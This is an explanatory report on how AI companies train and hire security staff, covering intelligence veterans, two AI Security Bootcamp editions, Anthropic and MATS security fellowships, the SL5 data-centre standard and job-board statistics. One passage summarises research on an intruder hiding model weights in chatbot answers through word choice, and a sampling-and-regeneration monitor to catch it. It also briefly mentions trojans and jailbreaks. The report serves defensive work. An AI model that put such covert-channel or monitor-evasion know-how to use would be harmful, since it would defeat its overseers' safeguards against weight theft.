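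The regulations in the eCFR also cover foreign ownership, control and influence, so a company with large foreign investors may have more to explain. The senior manager needs a clearance, so a company run by a foreign citizen could find it difficult to get approval at all.

None of this prevents an AI company from hiring former intelligence staff. Model weights that a company has trained for its own business are not normally classified, so neither the company nor the people who guard them need clearances. The company needs government approval only if it wants its staff to keep receiving classified information. For most AI companies, the rules limit access to government information much more than hiring.

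### From the agencies to private employers

Many Israeli veterans go into commercial security. Cohen and Freilich name Check Point and Palo Alto Networks, two large security companies, among those founded by veterans of the army's technology units. They also report that about 100 veterans of Unit 81 who served between 2003 and 2010 founded 50 start-ups over the following decade, worth more than $10 billion in total. These figures show that the veterans' skills were valuable outside the army, but we can't tell from them how many veterans can protect an AI company, since founding a business takes different abilities.

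Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, made a prominent move into AI in June 2024, when OpenAI appointed him to its board and the board's safety and security committee. He can ask the company's executives hard questions about defending against attacks by states, but his appointment does not show how well its engineers can do so.

The Israeli army also lets some of its cyber staff work at private companies for a time and then return, to keep people who might otherwise leave for better pay. Others serve part-time while they study or work in industry. An AI company could host experienced operators in the same way, and they would bring the expertise that research fellows mostly come to acquire.

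Someone who joins an agency to move into AI security later may be disappointed. One commenter on Zabel and Muehlhauser's post doubted the value of junior government jobs, expecting them to offer less choice of problems and fewer good mentors. Another suggested working for a defence contractor instead, which could also lead to a clearance and would pay much better. The first commenter's worry may not apply everywhere, since GCHQ promises every trainee a mentor and Unit 81's veterans remember great freedom, but recruiters and proud veterans are probably less likely than others to describe bad mentoring.

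Employers cannot easily check what a former intelligence officer has done. She can give her job title and dates of service, but may not be able to describe her best operation, and her old supervisor can't describe it either. Her clearance doesn't help much, since it shows that the government trusted her with secrets, not that she was good at her job. An employer can set her a practical test or, as Israeli start-ups often do, ask someone who served with her. One founder from Unit 81 called a team that had already worked together "a substantial force multiplier". AI safety organisations rely on mentors' references for much the same reason, but an AI company whose security staff have never worked in intelligence may know nobody to ask.

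Vetting doesn't guarantee loyalty either. Edward Snowden had a Top Secret clearance and was working for an NSA contractor when he copied a huge number of the agency's documents, which he gave to journalists in 2013. The United States now relies less on checking people every five years and more on continuous searches of records for signs of trouble. By 2026 these searches covered roughly 984,000 contractor staff. An AI company that hires from the agencies still has to limit what each recruit can access and watch for unusual use of the model weights, as with anyone else.

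## The AI Security Bootcamp: from training researchers to converting professionals

In London in August 2025, the AI Security Bootcamp taught security to people who already knew machine learning. In Singapore in April 2026, it taught AI to people who already worked in security. According to 80,000 Hours, teaching AI to security professionals is a much easier way to produce people who know both fields. The bootcamp's change of audience seems to support that view, but its organisers have not said why they made it.

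### London and Singapore

AI Security Bootcamp (2025) offered 20 places in its London edition to AI safety researchers and engineers in the early stages of learning security. Applicants needed a working knowledge of deep learning, the method behind modern AI systems, and had to be comfortable programming in Python, but they did not need a security background. The organisers thought the best sign of interest was having explored the subject independently.

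In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI Security Bootcamp asked applicants to its Singapore program for at least five years of hands-on security experience, the same number the CISSP normally requires. In a second post, on the discussion site LessWrong, it gave no number of years and encouraged people to apply if they had a strong background in just one of the course's subjects.

| | London, August 2025 | Singapore, April 2026 |
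|---|---|---|
| Length | Four weeks, the last optional | Seven days, plus preparatory work |
| Places | 20 | 10 to 12 |
| Intended participants | AI safety researchers and engineers | Security professionals |
| Machine learning | Working knowledge expected | None required |
| Security | Optional | Five years or more in one call, a strong background in the other |
| Selection | Form, simple coding test, conversation | Form, short work exercise, 30-minute interview |
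| Final project | One week with a mentor | None listed |

A day in London began with a lecture or a close look at a well-known vulnerability. Participants then worked on programming exercises in pairs until dinner and read in the evening for the next day. The course started with cryptography, the basics of Linux security and attacks on network protocols. It then covered AI infrastructure, including containers (which keep programs apart on a shared machine) and attacks through third-party software. The last taught part covered attacks on the models themselves, such as trojans, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. In the optional fourth week, participants could build a defence, reproduce a famous attack in a controlled environment, or try to break into a system with permission.

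The organisers were still advertising for instructors while they took applications, and they wanted people to write exercises in June and July. Disappointing results in August might therefore have come from new teaching material rather than the choice of participants.

The Singapore course left out the general introduction to security. On the first day, participants would work out who might attack a particular AI system and how, and later in the week they would attack and defend that system. The next two days covered attacks on models, including prompts that bypass chatbots' safeguards. The course then covered infrastructure, the protection of model weights (with RAND's report as a text), data centres, and finally AI control and hardware governance.

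The infrastructure day shows why five years of experience could save so much time. An engineer with that background knows that a program can escape its container. She may not know that an AI program also needs access to specialised chips, and that the software connecting the container to those chips can provide another way out. The course used flaws in Nvidia's version of this software as case studies. A day is probably enough to show her where to look, but a typical London participant would first have had to learn how containers work.

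The Singapore course also covered subjects that the London call did not mention, such as physical security, staff vetting and ways to verify that countries are complying with an AI treaty. Seven days is very little time for all of this, so the course probably worked best as a survey. One of its aims was to show participants how to get jobs at AI companies, in government and at research institutions.

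### Why the audience changed

In the Singapore calls, the organisers argued that AI creates weaknesses that ordinary security training does not cover, and that existing AI security courses focus on applications such as chatbots. These are good reasons to teach security professionals about AI, but they do not explain why the organisers stopped recruiting researchers.

The London participants may have learned less than the organisers had hoped, or learned a lot but been unable to find security jobs. Other things changed too. Nitzan Shulman, head of cyber security at the careers adviser Heron, became the security lead. People with jobs can take a week off more easily than a month. The Singapore course also overlapped with Black Hat Asia and ended two days before DEF CON Singapore, two security conferences that would bring professionals to the city anyway.

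Neither edition appears to have published results, such as what participants could do afterwards or where they went to work. The change of audience therefore does not prove that the first edition failed. Pranav Gade, who created the bootcamp, also led the Singapore edition, so he evidently thought the idea was worth continuing.

*AI Safety x Cybersecurity Meetup*, the announcement of an evening event during the Singapore course, lists the bootcamp's participants as security professionals from Meta, Microsoft, LinkedIn, IBM and the games company Niantic, plus doctoral researchers from Cambridge and Berkeley. The organisers may have relaxed the five-year rule for the doctoral researchers, unless those researchers had worked in security before.

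The organisers could have compared the two editions by giving both groups the same badly protected AI system to repair before and after the course. The test beforehand would matter most, because the Singapore group would probably have done better than the London group without any teaching.

### Two hundred hours and nine thousand

If the London participants worked 50 hours a week for all four weeks, they spent 200 hours on security. That is about 2 per cent of the five years' experience sought in the first Singapore call, assuming an 1,800-hour working year. The figure is 1.7 per cent without the optional week, and 1.9 per cent using ISC2's 2,080-hour working year.

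For the bootcamp to teach as much as five years of work, each hour would have to teach as much as 45 hours on the job. That is less implausible than it sounds, because much of an analyst's work is repetitive and a teacher can set exercises that aren't. If an analyst learned something in only one working hour in ten, five years would contain 900 useful hours, and the bootcamp's hours would equal 22 per cent of that number. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it surely varies from job to job.

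Some lessons also take months to learn. Suppose that in August an engineer restricts who can read the model weights, and in November a colleague quietly grants an exception to meet a deadline. The engineer learns from this only if she still works there. A four-week course could describe the case, but participants would not have to find the exception themselves or argue with the colleague about removing it.

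The ratio measures time, so it doesn't show how much skill a particular task requires. Two hundred hours could easily be enough to persuade an alignment researcher to stop keeping sensitive files on his laptop and to teach him to store them properly, but they are very unlikely to prepare him to run a company's defences against a foreign state.

The same calculation gives 70 hours for Singapore, assuming ten-hour days and excluding preparatory work. An engineer with five years' experience would finish with 9,000 hours of security and 70 of AI. A London participant with two years in machine learning would finish with 3,600 hours of machine learning and 200 of security. Both would know one subject much better than the other. The Singapore graduate is the better candidate for a security job only if 70 hours of AI are enough for that job.

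### How much AI a security engineer needs

80,000 Hours supports its view mainly by arguing that security engineers can teach themselves the AI knowledge they need, which is mostly conceptual. It adds that many AI safety leaders know a lot about AI but have little hands-on security experience, and sometimes think an idea is new when security people have already worked on it. This second point is a good reason to hire security people, but it has no bearing on which subject is quicker to learn.

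The claim compares different depths of knowledge. An engineer who protects stored model weights needs to know how large the files are, which programs read them during training and why researchers make copies, but not how to train a better model. She might need years to learn to do original alignment research, while a researcher might need only a few weeks to learn enough to understand his security team's decisions. The asymmetry comes from what security jobs require, so it may well hold for those jobs even if it isn't true of the two subjects in general.

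Heron's research fellowship relies on the same assumption. *Heron AI Security Fellowship* describes a four-month, mostly remote programme in which experienced security professionals work in small teams with expert advisers. They aim to produce publishable results, prototypes or technical reports, and receive $1,000 to $2,000 for each stage they complete. Applicants need no experience of AI, but a strong background in security or cryptography is essential. A second listing, *AI Security Fellowship*, says only that applicants with such a background take priority. An AI system wrote both listings, so the difference may mean nothing.

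Fellows choose to work between 8 and 30 hours a week, or between 136 and 510 hours over 17 weeks. The maximum is more than twice the hours it took to complete the London bootcamp. At the lower end, a fellow could keep a full-time security job.

If Heron's fellows do good work, that will be evidence that security people can contribute to AI security research without much previous knowledge of AI. It would not show that a fellowship can produce security expertise, because Heron requires applicants to already have it. The fellowship also may not supply AI companies with more security operators, since the fellows spend their time on research and some may prefer to stay in it.

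A survey of employers gives some support to the idea that people can learn enough about AI quickly. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that several of the 38 leaders thought one to three years of relevant experience could be enough. These candidates could get sufficient AI context from a fellowship or a course run by BlueDot, which teaches beginners about AI safety. The leaders made an exception for technical AI research, which could include some of the Heron fellows' projects.

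The survey covered all kinds of jobs, and "several" of 38 may be only a handful. Barnes lists chiefs of staff, people with policy experience and Mandarin speakers among the hardest people for these employers to hire. The list does not include security specialists, perhaps because few of the organisations had a security team.

These sources are also not independent. Barnes wrote for the newsletter of 80,000 Hours, which recommends both Heron's fellowship and the bootcamp. Heron's head of cyber security helped run the bootcamp's Singapore edition, and Open Philanthropy paid for the London edition and has supported Heron. They may all be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately.

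### A bootcamp that admits beginners

AI Security Forum's *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security* still tries to teach security to newcomers. It is free, lasts two to six weeks and requires no background in security, though its organisers, Wrena Sproat and Caleb Parikh, expect most participants to be comfortable with coding, basic networking or the command line.

Each day of the two-week syllabus covers one type of weakness and a defence against it, usually with a historical example. One morning, participants discuss the NotPetya malware of 2017, which spread quickly through networks in which every machine could reach every other. They then practise dividing a network into small segments, so that an intruder who gets into one machine cannot easily reach the rest. On other days they practise tying an employee's login to a particular device, or protecting model weights while they are in a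 chip's memory.

A typical day has one hour of lecture and seven hours of practical work, so ten days come to 80 hours. That is slightly more than the Singapore course would total at ten hours a day. One bootcamp therefore gives beginners about as much time to learn security as the other gives professionals to learn about AI.

This does not directly contradict 80,000 Hours, which has different jobs in mind. AI Security Forum expects participants to use what they learn to evaluate proposals for secure systems, judge whether a defence would stop a sophisticated attacker, and help plan for threats. A policy analyst or an AI control researcher could benefit from that without ever being responsible for a live network. The course would be much stronger evidence against the asymmetry if beginners who had taken it could set up these defences at an AI company and keep them working for a year, but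 no such results appear to be public.

Teaching from famous breaches also makes security look easier than it is. A participant who studies NotPetya on the day about dividing networks already knows which defence was missing. A company's security team has to choose among dozens of possible improvements before it knows which attack will come, and money spent on dividing networks can't be spent on better logins. An instructor could reproduce some of this difficulty by giving participants a limited budget and several possible incidents, without telling them which one they would face.

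As an alternative to a fellowship, 80,000 Hours suggests that beginners quickly become expert in one narrow area, such as a particular method of verifying hardware. Such a specialist could be useful long before she had the broad experience to lead a security team. But if she joined a small organisation where nobody else knew much about security, she would have to catch her own mistakes.

### Engineers who already run the machines

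The claim that people can learn about AI quickly is least convincing for those who protect the infrastructure on which companies train models. Chaver lists both experienced security engineers and people who have worked in depth with machine-learning systems, especially infrastructure and hardware, among the scarcest talent. She calls her investigation relatively shallow, but 80,000 Hours also mentions an acute shortage of people who combine deep security experience with a real understanding of modern machine learning.

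Suppose a company wants to limit how much data can leave its training cluster, so that a thief cannot copy the weights. A security engineer can set the limit, but the engineer who runs the cluster knows that it regularly backs up all the weights to another site. A strict limit would stop the backups, and a thief could use any exception made for them to copy the weights out. After a week's course, the security engineer might know to ask about backups, but she would still need someone who understands the cluster to help her design a safe way to make them.

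The London approach might suit these engineers better than the Singapore one. Someone who has run AI systems for five years already has the knowledge that Chaver finds scarce, and 200 hours of security training could make her much more useful. But the London call was not aimed specifically at such people, since it asked for experience of training or evaluating models, which someone can get on a cluster that other people maintain.

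She would not have to become a security specialist either. A security professional who has mentored people in effective altruism for several years now argues against sending every IT or infrastructure worker into security. In the mentor's experience, good engineers greatly improve security by building reliable, defensible systems, sometimes better than a specialist could. The mentor expects an organisation with an IT team and one security specialist to be safer than one with a security team and no other technology staff.

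That comparison is extreme, and AI companies don't have to choose between the two. Still, the argument suggests judging a bootcamp partly by how much its graduates improve security in the jobs they already have. An infrastructure engineer who takes the course and returns to her old job won't count as a new security worker. But she could do more to protect the weights there than in a junior security job, where she would have to ask her former colleagues to make the changes.

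### Barriers for experienced people

Few security professionals have moved into the field, even though they may be able to learn what they need about AI in weeks. *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care* (2026), written by a former acting technical director at Australia's signals intelligence agency, puts the world's security workforce at about five million. Many of these workers have become cynical after years of exaggerated claims about AI products. Their employers pay them to prevent ransomware and satisfy regulators, and may not pay for training in anything else. Those who do worry about advanced AI often don't know what job to look for.

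The same writer recommends free courses such as the AI Security Bootcamp, because employees can take them without asking their employer for money. The writer runs a paid AI security course and reports that its participants, many sceptical at first, always finish it alarmed about AI. If this is typical, it may be easier to interest security people in catastrophic risk than Open Philanthropy found in 2019. But a teacher's impression of paying customers is weak evidence, and LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against AI-assisted writing.

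Professionals who have decided to move into AI safety can still find it hard to enter the field. One set of interviews covered 18 professionals trying to do so, with 15 years' experience on average, and seven people who led organisations or worked on recruitment. One senior candidate went through eight hiring stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Nine candidates did not know what employers were looking for, and three organisations said they had difficulty judging experience from outside the field. Some screening questions tested whether candidates knew the AI safety community, such as which events they had attended.

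Employers had reasons to be careful. One received 670 applications for a single post, and another found that candidates with impressive careers in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials. The interviews probably overrepresent frustrated people, since most candidates came forward after an earlier article about the same problem. The candidates came from many fields, including law, policy, healthcare and technology, so a security engineer may have an easier time. 80,000 Hours tells experienced security people to start applying immediately because they might find work faster than they expect.

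She could have the same trouble at a small AI safety organisation where nobody can judge her security work. A week in Singapore would give her a credential that people in AI safety recognise, though it would not make her much better at security. It would also introduce her to someone like Shulman, who could explain to an employer what her previous jobs involved. For a participant with five years' experience, that introduction might help more than the lectures. A beginner could get the same introduction, but Shulman would have much less to tell the employer.

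## Security tracks inside the Anthropic and MATS fellowships

The Anthropic and MATS fellowships both now have a security track, which is the best evidence against the claim that fellowships could not produce security expertise. Keri Warr, technical lead of the team that secures Anthropic's infrastructure, has supervised MATS fellows and is a potential mentor in Anthropic's fellowship. Few people are better placed to teach a newcomer how to protect model weights. The strength of the evidence depends on whom the tracks admit and how closely the fellows work with real systems.

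### Anthropic's AI Security Fellows

Anthropic pays its AI Security Fellows $3,850 a week, about three times the MATS stipend, for four months of full-time research. At 40 hours a week for 17 weeks, that comes to 680 hours and about $65,000. Fellows also get around $15,000 a month for computing power. They can work from shared offices in Berkeley or London, or remotely from the United States, Britain or Canada. They must already have the right to work there because Anthropic does not sponsor their visas.

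Besides Warr, the potential mentors are Nicholas Carlini, Evyatar Ben Asher, Keane Lucas and Newton Cheng. Mentors pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with the mentor. The project should end in something public, such as a paper.

For its May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic sought people to help "accelerate defensive use of AI to secure code and infrastructure". A fellow might build an AI system that finds flaws in widely used software before attackers do. Such security research would probably help Anthropic too, but it is different from defending Anthropic's network.

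Anthropic gives two examples of past security projects. In one, fellows built AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities in smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain) and two previously unknown flaws. In the other, a fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) after seeing only a handful of attacks. Anthropic describes this work as a key component of the safeguards on models released under its ASL-3 standard, but blocking jailbreaks does not prevent someone from stealing a model's weights.

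Anthropic does not report separately what share of its security fellows publish papers. It first attributed its best-known figure, that over 80 per cent of fellows produced papers, to "previous cohorts" of the fellowship and later to just one of them. It now reports that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025 and that over 65 per cent have published work. This figure may be lower because it includes people who are still writing. A high figure for security fellows would show only that they had produced research.

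### Admission without experience

The fellowship is open to promising technical people "regardless of previous experience", so a new graduate who has never worked in security can apply. Python is the only technical skill that every applicant must have. USC Viterbi (2026), the University of Southern California's engineering school, advertised the January 2027 cohort to recent and upcoming graduates and told them they did not need a doctorate, machine learning experience or published papers.

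She still has to get through a reference check, technical tests, interviews and a discussion of research. Anthropic also suggests that she would be a particularly good fit if she had looked for vulnerabilities, tested other people's defences or earned bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws. A student can do much of this in her spare time, and for a research project Anthropic might reasonably prefer her to someone with years in a routine security job.

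Anthropic therefore no longer requires a career in security, but it still requires ability. It does not publish how many of its security fellows were new to the field. It reports that successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics, computer science and cybersecurity, but this covers all its tracks. If most of the security fellows had already reported vulnerabilities, the fellowship found talented people early and gave them a mentor and a budget. If several started with little more than Python and produced good security research four months later, their results would refute the claim that a fellowship cannot train security researchers.

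### Working outside the company's systems

Fellows "primarily use external infrastructure", such as open models and public APIs, so a security fellow at Anthropic mostly sees what a customer sees.

She can still learn a lot. She could rent a few servers with her computing budget, install an open model, give some colleagues accounts and ask another fellow to steal the weights. She would learn to restrict access and limit outgoing traffic, and find out which attacks her defences missed. She could also look for flaws in open-source software that AI companies use. The volunteers who maintain it would tell her if she was wrong, and she might have to persuade them that a flaw was worth fixing.

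However, her rented servers have no forgotten backups or old exceptions to the rules, and she can cut off all outgoing traffic without halting anyone's training run. She won't have to decide at night whether an unusual login comes from a spy or an engineer on holiday. A mentor can tell her about such things, but she won't learn nearly as much from an hour's conversation about an incident as she would from being responsible for one.

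Anthropic does not explain the restriction, but it makes sense. The company can admit people it hardly knows without giving each of them a route to the weights, and fellows can publish without first removing its secrets. Giving access to a new group of fellows every few months would also make it harder to keep access as limited as some of RAND's experts want. The word "primarily" leaves room for exceptions, and some fellows get permanent jobs at the company, where they could learn the rest. The fellowship might therefore work well as the first stage of an operator's training, even if four months on outside systems cannot complete it.

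### Who gets into MATS's security track

MATS separates its Systems Security track from work on jailbreaks. Fellows in the track study how to protect data centres, computing clusters, hardware supply chains and model weights. The autumn 2026 programme runs from 28 September to 4 December. By the end, each project should have a concrete output, such as a security audit, a prototype defence or a demonstration of an attack. MATS hopes that AI companies' security teams will use the results.

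For its security track, MATS looks for people with "real depth in systems or security work" who are fluent in at least one area, such as cryptography, vulnerability research or chip security. Machine-learning expertise is optional. Strong candidates have come from technology companies' security teams, government security work, chip design and hacking contests, among other places. Most of them had learned a security or engineering skill before they came to MATS, so the track largely directs existing skill towards AI.

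Some streams ask for less. One on an earlier list for the track offered fellows the chance to study side channels in AI chips, which are physical traces, such as radio signals, sound or changes in power use, that reveal what a chip is doing. Some models send each piece of text through only some of their parts, and an eavesdropper might use these traces to work out which parts were active and then guess the words. Applicants did not need hardware experience, but they had to know what voltage and current are, and to have trained or adapted a small language model and written a research paper, if only for a class. The mentors planned to work alongside fellows for two to four hours a week, on top of a weekly meeting. If a beginner learned to carry out a new attack on real chips this way, the fellowship would have produced at least narrow security expertise.

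| Programme or stream | Background required | What fellows work on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI Security Fellows | Fluent Python | Mostly open models and public APIs |
| MATS, side channels | A small language model trained or adapted, basic electronics | Real chips and measuring equipment |
| MATS, Keri Warr | Some experience in each of software engineering, security and machine learning | Tools and techniques that AI companies could use within a year |
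| MATS, SL5 Task Force | At least three years in security or infrastructure engineering, and experience of leading a project | A prototype of a highly secure data centre |

The stream that brings fellows closest to a working facility also requires the most experience of the four. This may be partly because mentors with attractive projects can be selective. A novice in a data centre also needs supervision and can do more damage.

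### Catching a thief in a model's answers

*Keri Warr*, MATS's description of Warr's stream, gives the aim as developing techniques that would let AI companies reach SL4 and SL5. Topics include preventing the theft of weights, securing clusters and using AI to detect insider threats. Fellows need "non-zero experience" in all three fields, and Warr prefers significant depth in two. They should be willing to give up an impressive-looking project for one that will matter within 12 months. Warr would like working open-source code as well as papers, and considers bringing an existing method closer to everyday use a good week's work. These priorities are closer to an operator's than to those of most academic researchers.

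Three MATS fellows, Roy Rinberg, Daniel Reuter and Adam Karvonen, worked with Warr and Alexander Hoover to study one way thieves could get a model's weights out of a company. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an intruder who controls one of the servers that answer users' questions. The company has to let answers out, so the intruder hides pieces of the weights inside them. A language model usually picks each word partly at random from several plausible ones. The intruder can instead choose words that encode the weights, and the text will still look normal.

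The defence uses the fact that a computer's random choices are repeatable. It works roughly like this:

1. The company logs each question and answer, along with the versions of the model and code and the seed, a number that determines the random choices.
2. A separate server picks some of these answers at random and generates them again from the same seed, using copies of the model and code that the company trusts.
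3. The company looks for suspicious differences between the two versions.

Suppose the second server checks 1 per cent of answers, choosing each independently. If the intruder has tampered with *n* answers, the chance that the server checks none of them is 0.99 to the power *n*. That chance is 37 per cent for 100 answers but less than 1 per cent for 500. A large model does not fit into a few answers, so even a light check would probably include some of the altered ones.

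Recognising them is harder, because the same calculation can come out slightly differently on two machines, so an honest answer may not match its copy exactly. Warr has since co-written other papers on this kind of checking, including one on coping with such differences. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), also from MATS, addresses the related problem of continuous monitoring. A company that checked an ordinary statistical test after every answer would eventually raise a false alarm by chance. An anytime-valid test keeps the risk of a false alarm below a fixed limit however often the company checks.

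This is good evidence that fellows can do security research on a problem that AI companies actually have, though it doesn't show how much of the work Warr did. But such research leaves the operational work to others. Rinberg and colleagues specify which parts of the system a company must be able to trust, and an operator then has to make those parts trustworthy, for instance by making sure that the intruder cannot alter the logs. She also has to protect the customers' private questions in those logs, decide whether the checking server needs ordinary access controls or complete isolation from the network, and persuade someone to pay for generating answers twice. When the alarm goes off, she has to decide whether to take the service offline.

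### A prototype data centre

The SL5 Task Force began in March 2025 and aims to let AI companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It plans to build a prototype data centre with AI companies this year. Its stream includes visiting the data centre and physically testing its components, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*. Other fellows might research suppliers, build simple hardware, or measure how much a network without outside connections slows researchers down. Fellows check in with their mentors in writing every day and may be able to work alongside the task force's engineers in its offices one or more days a week.

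This is about as close to operational work as these fellowships come. A fellow who orders a component may learn that the supplier cannot prove where it was made, or that the secure version will take another six months to arrive. She would not learn this on a practice range. But the task force calls its facilities "mock" data centres, and presumably they hold no secret model and serve no customers. A fellow who leaves a door open there would therefore learn something useful without causing the security incident that the same mistake would cause at Anthropic.

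This stream would not teach anyone security from scratch. Applicants need at least three years of experience in security engineering, infrastructure engineering or similar work, and must have led a successful project with at least two other people. Preferred qualifications include experience building facilities for classified information. MATS discourages people who need heavily structured guidance from applying. The mentors want to turn strong engineers into project leaders or founders.

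### What the SL5 standard specifies

The task force's best-known product so far is the SL5 standard of March 2026, whose six authors include the MATS fellow Yoav Tzfati. Thiergart and colleagues designed it to protect against an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, written as an overlay on the US government's general catalogue of security controls. An overlay lists only what a company must add or change, so a company that already follows the catalogue can see what SL5 would require.

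The draft covers networks, buildings, hardware, staff and suppliers. The whole SL5 network would have no connection to the outside world. The weights would sit in enclaves within that network, each in a single building. Links between buildings would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic. Rooms where staff could access protected information would have no wireless devices, and shielding would keep electronic signals from leaking out.

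One of the main protections against theft is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, and it works even if nobody notices the thief. The time a thief needs is the size of the weights divided by the permitted speed. Stealing one terabyte of weights would take about 12 days at one megabyte a second, and more than three years at ten kilobytes a second. These figures are only illustrations, because Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set a limit.

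The limit also restricts everyone else. It protects the weights only if they are much larger than the answers and results that have to leave the enclave, so Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's private reasoning before sending out its answers. A company that trains one model across several sites would have to carry large transfers between them on encrypted disks, and they admit that such training might become infeasible. Someone at the company has to weigh this disruption against the risk of theft, and she cannot learn from the standard how much delay the company's researchers will accept.

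### Why the slow items come first

The draft leaves out many ordinary controls because it starts with the measures that take longest to arrange. The task force wants companies to be able to implement SL5 within six months of deciding to. Six months is long enough to change a password rule, but not to construct a shielded building or redesign a chip.

Chips are the clearest case. Thiergart and colleagues want each AI chip to block its host computer from reading the chip's memory, even if an intruder controls the host. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, this protection depends partly on the host's own processor. A chip designer has to add such a feature before the design goes to the factory. An AI company that waits until 2028 to ask for it will not be able to buy chips with that feature six months later at any price.

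Finding trustworthy staff also takes time. The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity, and people in the most sensitive jobs would be interviewed, closely monitored and checked again every 13 months. Only people at the top level could enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two of them would have to be present at all times. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without the government's help.

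These rules would make an operational fellowship harder. A fellow on a ten-week programme might spend much of it waiting for vetting, and would then need a cleared employee with her whenever she entered the protected rooms. She could get provisional access during vetting, but only with additional safeguards. As AI companies get better at protecting their weights, visitors will be able to learn less by working alongside them.

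### The people behind the standard

Tzfati was already experienced when he worked on the standard. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's staff profile, *Yoav Tzfati*, he had led the engineering of a project at the security company CyCognito that automated the search for ways an attacker could get in. The project cut the time analysts needed to prepare a demonstration from six days to half a day. He had also served as a mechanical designer in a technological unit and had already been through MATS once, studying ways to test alignment techniques. He now works for the task force.

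His co-authors had varied backgrounds. The institute's profile *Luis Cosio* describes a technologist with 15 years in cloud computing, security and AI. *Peter Wagstaff* describes a former Amazon Robotics employee who leads the work on network security, and *Philip Reiner* describes a former White House and Pentagon official. The author known only as Guy had searched for vulnerabilities in low-level software. Thiergart, the lead author, came from machine learning and had been a MATS fellow in 2023, when she helped develop a method of steering a model by changing its internal activity. She then spent two years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she founded the technical governance team, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Lisa Thiergart*.

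None of these biographies describes someone who has run security for a large company. The acknowledgements do list people with that kind of experience: the chief information security officer of OpenAI, former holders of that post at Google Cloud and Google DeepMind, and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. They also list Warr, as well as Jason Clinton and Jarrah Bloomfield, who gave advice on security careers in 2023 and are both now at Anthropic. The task force consulted about 100 people in its technical group alone. Thiergart and colleagues note that the people they thank do not necessarily endorse the draft.

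A MATS fellow can co-write a serious security standard, but this one had help from some of the most experienced people in the profession. That is no criticism of Tzfati, since a good standard needs somebody to collect what experts know, notice where they disagree and write it down. Alignment researchers learn to do much the same. This work may be one of the most useful things a short fellowship can contribute to security, because the experts don't have time to do it themselves. Whether the advice is good will be clearer once someone has tried to build and run a facility that follows it.

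### Security researchers with doctorates

Universities have long trained security researchers through mentorship. A doctoral student works on original problems under a supervisor for several years, publishes the results and defends a thesis. Steven Bellovin, a Columbia University computer science professor who researches security and privacy, has a doctorate in computer science, according to a National Academies biography. Daniel Votipka was a doctoral student when he interviewed hackers and software testers. Two examples are not enough to judge how well doctorates work, but few people would deny that doctorates produce security researchers. Mentored research can therefore teach at least some security expertise.

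An Anthropic fellow's 680 hours, though, are less than 8 per cent of a five-year doctorate at 1,800 hours a year. A few months can be enough for one good paper if the mentor picks the problem, but an independent researcher also has to choose problems and know what others have already tried. A fellow who is new to security could easily mistake an old idea for a new one, and would depend on the mentor to notice.

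Doctoral students often work on systems that nobody else relies on, so a doctorate doesn't necessarily produce an operator either. But students can combine academic research with operational work, as those in the 2014 study of security operations centres did. An AI company could run a fellowship the same way, with the fellow spending part of the week on research and part on shift. The company would have to trust the fellow with its alerts, and would probably want her for longer than four months.

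### What became of the fellows

Tzfati and Thiergart are the two former MATS fellows in this area whose careers are easiest to follow. Tzfati went from security engineering through two MATS projects to a job in AI security. Thiergart went from an alignment project to leading a security organisation, although her work there is largely research, standards and coordination. Their careers are easy to follow because they succeeded, so they reveal little about the typical fellow. For most of the others, including the three who worked on hidden weights, no comparable public account exists of what they did before and after MATS.

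Neither MATS nor Anthropic appears to publish separate job outcomes for security fellows. MATS's 2025 alumni survey, described in *Where do MATS alumni go?*, covered cohorts going back to the first, and few respondents can have been security fellows. Only six people received offers in MATS's Compute Infrastructure track in summer 2026. Even if all six had gone on to defend AI companies, they would have filled only a small part of one company's security team.

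Anthropic's hiring figures cover the whole fellowship and have changed. Early in 2026 it reported that over 40 per cent of fellows in previous cohorts had received full-time offers, and a later notice gave a range of 25 to 50 per cent. It now says that over 35 per cent of past fellows joined the company to work on AI safety. It does not say how many of them were security fellows or which teams they joined. A security fellow who joined Warr's team would begin to get the operational experience that the fellowship could not provide, while one who joined a research team would probably go on writing papers.

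## How frontier AI companies hire security staff

Frontier AI companies advertise many security jobs, but few that a beginner could get. An analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board covers 3,654 postings in AI safety and security between March 2023 and March 2026, of which 645 came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The board tags each job with the skills it needs most, and 314 of the 645 (48.7 per cent) had the information security tag. The software engineering tag appeared on 39.2 per cent and the research tag on 37.1 per cent.

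The six companies posted 18 per cent of all the jobs but 46 per cent of the security jobs.

| | AI companies | All other employers |
|---|---|---|
| Postings | 645 | 3,009 |
| Security jobs | 314 (49% of postings) | 369 (12% of postings) |
| Security jobs that also need research | 52 (17% of security jobs) | 140 (38% of security jobs) |
| Security jobs that also need software engineering | 129 (41% of security jobs) | 102 (28% of security jobs) |

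The AI companies asked for research skills in only about one security job in six. Other employers asked for them in more than a third, and universities in 32 out of 45. This suggests the companies mainly want operators, and that a research fellowship is better preparation for security jobs elsewhere. The skill tags are crude, though, and an engineer may do some research even if it isn't tagged as one of her job's main skills.

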